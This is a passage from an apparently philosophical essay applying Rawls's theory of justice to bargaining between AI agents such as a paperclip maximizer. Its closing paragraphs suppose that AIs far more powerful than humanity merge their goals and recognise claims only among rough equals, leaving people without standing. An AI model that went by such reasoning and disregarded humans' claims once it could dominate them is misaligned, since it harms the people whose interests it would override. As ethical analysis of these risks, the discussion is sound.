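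When agents can't bind themselves completely, the strains of commitment may justify a guaranteed minimum instead of maximin. In the merger between P and R, where R gains a hundredth as much utility as P from each unit on the common scale, averaging gives P all 100 units and maximin gives R 99. If R could break the agreement and have a 40% chance of seizing all 100 units, it would keep any agreement that gave it at least 40, because it values every unit equally. If its chance were 5%, 5 units would be enough. But a minimum set this way depends on R's power to threaten P, which Rawls doesn't accept as a basis for justice.

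Besides avoiding rebellion, Rawls's parties want to avoid results that nobody could reasonably be expected to live with, such as a permanent loss of freedom. P has no threshold below which a result becomes intolerable, because falling from 10 units to none is the same loss to it as falling from 60 to 50. An agent might have such a threshold if it needed 20 units to keep something irreplaceable running, but guaranteeing it 20 would then be enough. If one party is a government acting for its citizens, Rawls's argument still fully applies to them, because people need food, safety and freedom whatever their government has promised.

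Giving this protection only to parties that can't bind themselves would reward an agent for pretending that it couldn't keep a harsh bargain, or for refusing to develop the ability to keep one. Parties behind the veil could avoid this by guaranteeing both sides the same minimum.

Rawls gives self-respect, which he calls perhaps the most important primary good, as another reason to reject average utility. People with self-respect believe their plans are worth carrying out and are confident that they can carry them out. Without it, he writes, people sink into "apathy and cynicism." Self-respect usually depends on the respect of others, and he thinks people find it harder to maintain when they must accept less so that those already better off can have more.

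P would pursue paperclips just as hard if every other agent thought them worthless. It needs an accurate estimate of what it can achieve, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. An AI with more humanlike motives might need approval, so the parties would have to know what kind of agents they could turn out to be before giving self-respect any weight.

### When one agent can dominate the rest

Rawls follows David Hume in describing the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. People live near one another and make conflicting claims on moderately scarce resources. Their powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Rawls says that without such conditions there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for courage if nothing threatened life or limb.

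Whether the parties' claims conflict depends on their goals. If P and Q could each use at most 40 units, 100 units would satisfy both and they wouldn't need weights. If each needed at least 99 units to achieve anything, no division could satisfy both, though they could toss a coin for the units. An agent that always wants more paperclips will always have reason to disagree with the others, however rich they all become.

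Cooperation must also produce a benefit. P and R each value every unit of resources equally, so if a war between them would destroy nothing, a merger would give them gains to share only if it used the resources more efficiently.

Rough equality of power is the condition most likely to fail. In the race between the United States and China that Forethought describes, for example, the loser may be unable to block anything the winner wants to do.

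This creates a tension in Rawls's account. Behind the veil, the parties ignore their power to threaten one another. But if justice applies only between rough equals, whether the weaker party can appeal to justice depends on power. An agent with a 60% chance of winning a war might owe its rival an equal share, while one that was certain to win might owe nothing. The stronger agent would have a reason to increase its lead until it owed its rival nothing.

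Rawls's defenders can reply that the circumstances of justice explain why people need principles, while section 77 explains who has a claim under them. Section 77 doesn't require any particular amount of power, so a weak agent with a sense of justice would keep its claim however strong its rival became. This reading seems better, because it would be strange to disregard threats when dividing resources but let an overwhelming threat cancel the whole obligation.

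It does leave the strong agent without a selfish reason to take part. Rawls argues that people who grow up under just institutions will usually want to act justly, and that doing so will be part of their own good. He doesn't try to persuade an egoist to become just. If P has no desire to act justly and no longer needs Q, the argument gives it no reason to share.

If several AIs far more powerful than humanity merged their goals, people would still have claims under section 77 and Carruthers's test of rational agency. But if the AIs recognized claims only among rough equals, people would have no more standing than animals do in Carruthers's account. He allows that we may have duties not to harm animals because other people care about them, just as the owner of a beautiful old building may have a duty to preserve it. He admits that this does not easily explain why it is wrong to torture a cat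 when nobody who cares will find out. People's protection would similarly depend on whether some of the AIs cared about them and could see how the others treated them.
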